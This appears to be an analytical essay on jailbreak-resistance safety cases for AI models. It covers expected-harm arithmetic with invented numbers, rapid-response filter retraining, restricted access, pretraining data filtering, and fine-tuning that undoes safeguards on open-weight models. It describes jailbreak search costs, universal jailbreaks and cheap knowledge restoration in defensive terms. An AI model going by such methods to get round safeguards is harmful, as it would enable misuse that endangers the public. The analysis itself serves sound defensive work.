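The next step converts the extra time into a lower chance of success. Suppose a novice with the unprotected model would send *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, then

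*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends *t* days will succeed. At ten requests a day, for example, 200 requests take 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the chance of success that the unprotected model would give after 20, and many people will have given up by then. The expected harm per year is

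*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attackers per year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates this once for a world with the protected model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the harm that the release adds, and the developer goes ahead only if it is below a threshold set in advance.

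Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. The red team may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to use the model. They assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't change the number of attackers, which seems optimistic if it makes the news.

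The method measures an attacker's effort in time, so cheaper computation matters if it lets a novice buy what would otherwise take weeks of work. AISI's automated search used only $330 of queries, but in the earlier example it would also have needed 6,600 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, slightly more than this novice has. At $0.25 each, they would cost $1,650. The novice would still need someone else to have invented and shared the search method.

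### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 novices a year try to cause a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, and the developer will accept at most 25 expected additional deaths a year. The safeguards make any given amount of progress take three times as long.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
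|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.075% | 1.14% | 0.15% |

The last column follows from the one before it. Someone who works against the safeguards for three months gets as far as someone with the unprotected model would in one month. One month against the safeguards achieves only as much as about ten days with the unprotected model, which is less than the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues assume any success requires.

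Multiplying the averages by 20 attackers and 1,000 deaths gives 15 expected deaths a year without the model, 228 with the unprotected model and 30 with the protected one. Releasing the protected model would therefore add 15 deaths a year, which is under the threshold, while releasing the unprotected model would add 213.

This conclusion is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' patience. If 15% of attackers, rather than 5%, were willing to spend nine months, and correspondingly fewer gave up after one, the protected model would add 35 deaths a year and fail the test, even with the same filter and red-team results. Developers can measure how long it takes to get past a filter, but they can only guess how many people want to cause a disaster and how patient they are. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious guesses, but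 warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

We can use the same numbers to work out how quickly the developer has to deal with jailbreaks. While a universal jailbreak is in circulation, the added harm is 213 deaths a year instead of 15. The yearly total reaches 25 once the model has been open to attack for about 18 days. If each jailbreak lasted three days, the developer could tolerate six a year. If cheaper computation helped attackers find 60 a year, the developer would have to close each one in about seven hours. This calculation is stricter than the simulation by Clymer and colleagues because it assumes attackers benefit from a jailbreak immediately. But it suggests a developer can offset cheaper attacks by responding faster, at least for a while.

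### Fixing jailbreaks quickly

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a developer can learn from a single successful attack. In their best method, a language model writes about 1,000 variations on one example of a jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests. The developer then retrains an input filter on the variations and on harmless prompts, so that the filter doesn't block everything.

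The team tried this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o. After one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the filter had not been trained on. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 12% when the team retrained the filter on the original examples alone and 1.3% when it used the full set of generated variations. Generating variations takes computation, so falling computing prices help the defender here.

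Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would notice successful jailbreaks soon after they happened. They also used fixed variants of known attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the system responds might design an attack to evade it.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that treats unusual inputs as possible new jailbreaks and learns from them. In tests, it blocked every attack after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update the filter it sells. AI agents write the training data, check it and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours for a new threat and about two hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over.

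These times are well within the one-month limit in the safety case, but they are measured from when staff have confirmed a new threat and collected at least 30 examples of it. Staff may never find 30 examples of a jailbreak that one careful attacker keeps secret. The threats Ming and colleagues describe, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese or questions about gambling, are also less serious than weapons development.

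Anthropic took nearly three weeks to restore Fable 5 with a new filter in June 2026, though it spent part of that time in talks with the government. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### When delay is worth having

A fast fix prevents harm only if the attacker still needs the model when the fix arrives. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when misuse takes a long series of exchanges, and consider it inadequate by itself when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. Clymer and colleagues likewise treat harms that happen within days as an unsolved problem. If a filter failed in March and was fixed in April, it could still stop a novice's months-long attempt to make a pathogen, but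 the fix would come too late to stop someone who needed only one flaw in a power company's software.

How long an answer obtained through a jailbreak stays useful also matters. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. On its draft severity scale, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would rate as severe. The same jailbreak today would rate zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A delay of a few months can therefore make a cyberattack worthless if defenders use the time to find and fix the vulnerability. Instructions for making a pathogen don't expire, so a saved copy would be just as useful after the developer fixed the filter. Delay would help only if society used it to prepare, for instance by stockpiling vaccines or improving outbreak detection.

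In the safety case's terms, such preparation reduces *D*, the damage from a success, or the chance of success. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to do this for software. In April 2026, the company withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public but let about 50 organisations use it to search their own code for vulnerabilities. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed and users install the update, so the number found overstates the protection gained so far.

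Delay helps least against a state, because a government can pay experts for months, replace thousands of accounts and keep a jailbreak secret until it needs it. The safety case avoids this problem by covering only novices, and requires separate evidence that the model wouldn't add much risk in the hands of anyone else. That may be true of a state with its own weapons scientists, who already know most of what the model could tell them. But the argument then depends on what the model can do, which the red team's hours don't measure.

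### How much weight safeguards can bear

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the AI research group EleutherAI, calls refusal training and input filters fragile because many jailbreaks are known. It says they are plausibly effective only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris went further. Their plan for countering catastrophic misuse assumed that attackers could jailbreak the model, and it relied on monitoring, bans and the police. On this view, a claim that a dangerous model is safe should never rest on post-training alone. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues fits this view because it combines refusal training with filters, identity checks, bans, bounties and daily updates.

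Anthropic is more confident that it can make attacks harder. It says that its filters make jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", and it aims to find and fix the major ones before malicious users find them. It compares this to ordinary software, which people rely on even though it always has vulnerabilities. The comparison fairly describes how most security works, and the worked example shows that an imperfect safeguard can prevent most of the added harm. However, Anthropic also notes that software vulnerabilities are easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but a retrained filter may still miss a new version of the same attack.

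Another argument is that strong safeguards on one model matter little if a comparable model has weak ones. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this by rating a jailbreak at zero if it gives attackers nothing that they couldn't get from other tools. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the Amazon report, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The argument is sound for capabilities that the models share. An attacker who can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 has no reason to spend thousands on Fable 5 unless Fable 5 can do something that Grok can't.

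But counting only the harm a new model adds can also excuse every developer at once. If a rival in the worked example had already released an equally capable model without safeguards, the expected toll would be 228 deaths a year with or without the new model. The new model would pass this test even if it had no safeguards, because it would add no expected deaths. Each company could then cite the others as a reason not to improve. A developer can reasonably use this comparison to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government assessing the danger to the public needs to look at the total risk from all models.

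### Defences that depend less on the price of an attempt

Unlike a filter, restricting access to a model prevents outsiders from making any jailbreak attempts at all. Cheaper computation doesn't help them, because they would first have to steal a partner's login, recruit an insider or steal the model itself. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison supported the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

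This level of ability was restricted only until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic says that they are the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. Anyone could now pay to try to jailbreak a model with these abilities, and its safety again depended partly on filters. The company kept this arrangement in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. To get the full benefit of restricted access, a developer has to withhold the dangerous abilities from its public product too, and give up the income from them.

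Withholding a specialised tool may also become less effective as AI agents get better at programming. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that such agents could help people modify biological AI tools or build harmful ones themselves.

A less drastic option is to answer risky requests with a weaker model. When a filter blocks a cyber request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The main benefit is that false alarms do less harm. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets an answer, so the developer can make the filter stricter. An attacker whose request is flagged gets no more than the weaker model would provide, however many times they repeat it. But a jailbreak that gets past the filter still reaches Fable 5, so the price of an attempt still matters.

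The developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material, so that a successful jailbreak would get only a poor answer. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the text that Anthropic's models learn from. On a test of harmful knowledge, this cut the model's lead over random guessing by about a third, without reducing its useful abilities. A successful attacker could still obtain the harmful knowledge that remained.

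*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the research paper published with EleutherAI's post of the same name, found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker could therefore look up the missing facts and ask the model to explain them. The developer of a hosted model can filter those prompts and search results, so removing training data works better alongside a filter than in place of one. Removing more data would give stronger protection, but much of the biology that a weapon-maker needs is also useful for developing medicines.

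### What happens when attackers can retrain the model

Removing knowledge is especially attractive for open-weight models because it is one of the few safeguards that remain after somebody downloads the model. However, an attacker can teach the model what the developer left out by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities measured the effects of filtering pretraining data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict, among other things, how a mutation will change a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, with and without proteins from viruses, and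 compared them.

Filtering mainly weakened predictions for viral proteins, and it worked better in larger models. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing.

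Larger models did cost more to restore. The largest was nearly five times the size of the model with 650 million parameters and took about three to six times as much computation to restore. If cost kept growing in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger than the largest would cost $4,700 to $7,900 to restore. This extrapolates far beyond the models tested, but even that amount would be within the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, and it would keep falling as computing got cheaper.

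Caution is warranted because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, tested a single design, and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They also left out the effort of finding suitable data, which is low for viral proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but might be high for other kinds of dangerous knowledge. AISI describes the safeguard as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* had already found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases.

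Text models seem no safer in this respect. *Deep Ignorance* reported that its filtered model, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the limit at several hundred steps for the best methods of erasing knowledge after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even 10,000 steps on a model of that size would cost less than $100 for someone who had the data and the skill. Customers of a hosted model can't do this unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and then the developer can inspect the training data first.

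### Why open-weight models lose rate limits and filters

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't count flagged requests or close an account. The developer can supply a filter with the model, but the user can leave it out. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can remove the code meant to prevent harmful uses or reverse the model's safety training, and they may also use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar hosted ones. Account bans can't stop them from practicing privately in this way.

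The argument from attacker compute is strongest for open-weight models. The attacker pays only for hardware, data and skill, and pays less as computing gets cheaper. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. It argues that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards on any model, so developers can only hope to make this difficult enough.

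Developers also can't fix or withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the one-month limit in the safety case has no equivalent. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends judging such a model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. In the worked example, that would mean counting all 213 added deaths a year from the start, however well the model refused harmful requests at release.

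A hosted model's safeguards can stay useful only until open-weight models catch up, and that time has become shorter for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Even a filter that holds for two years may therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare for a particular cyber ability.
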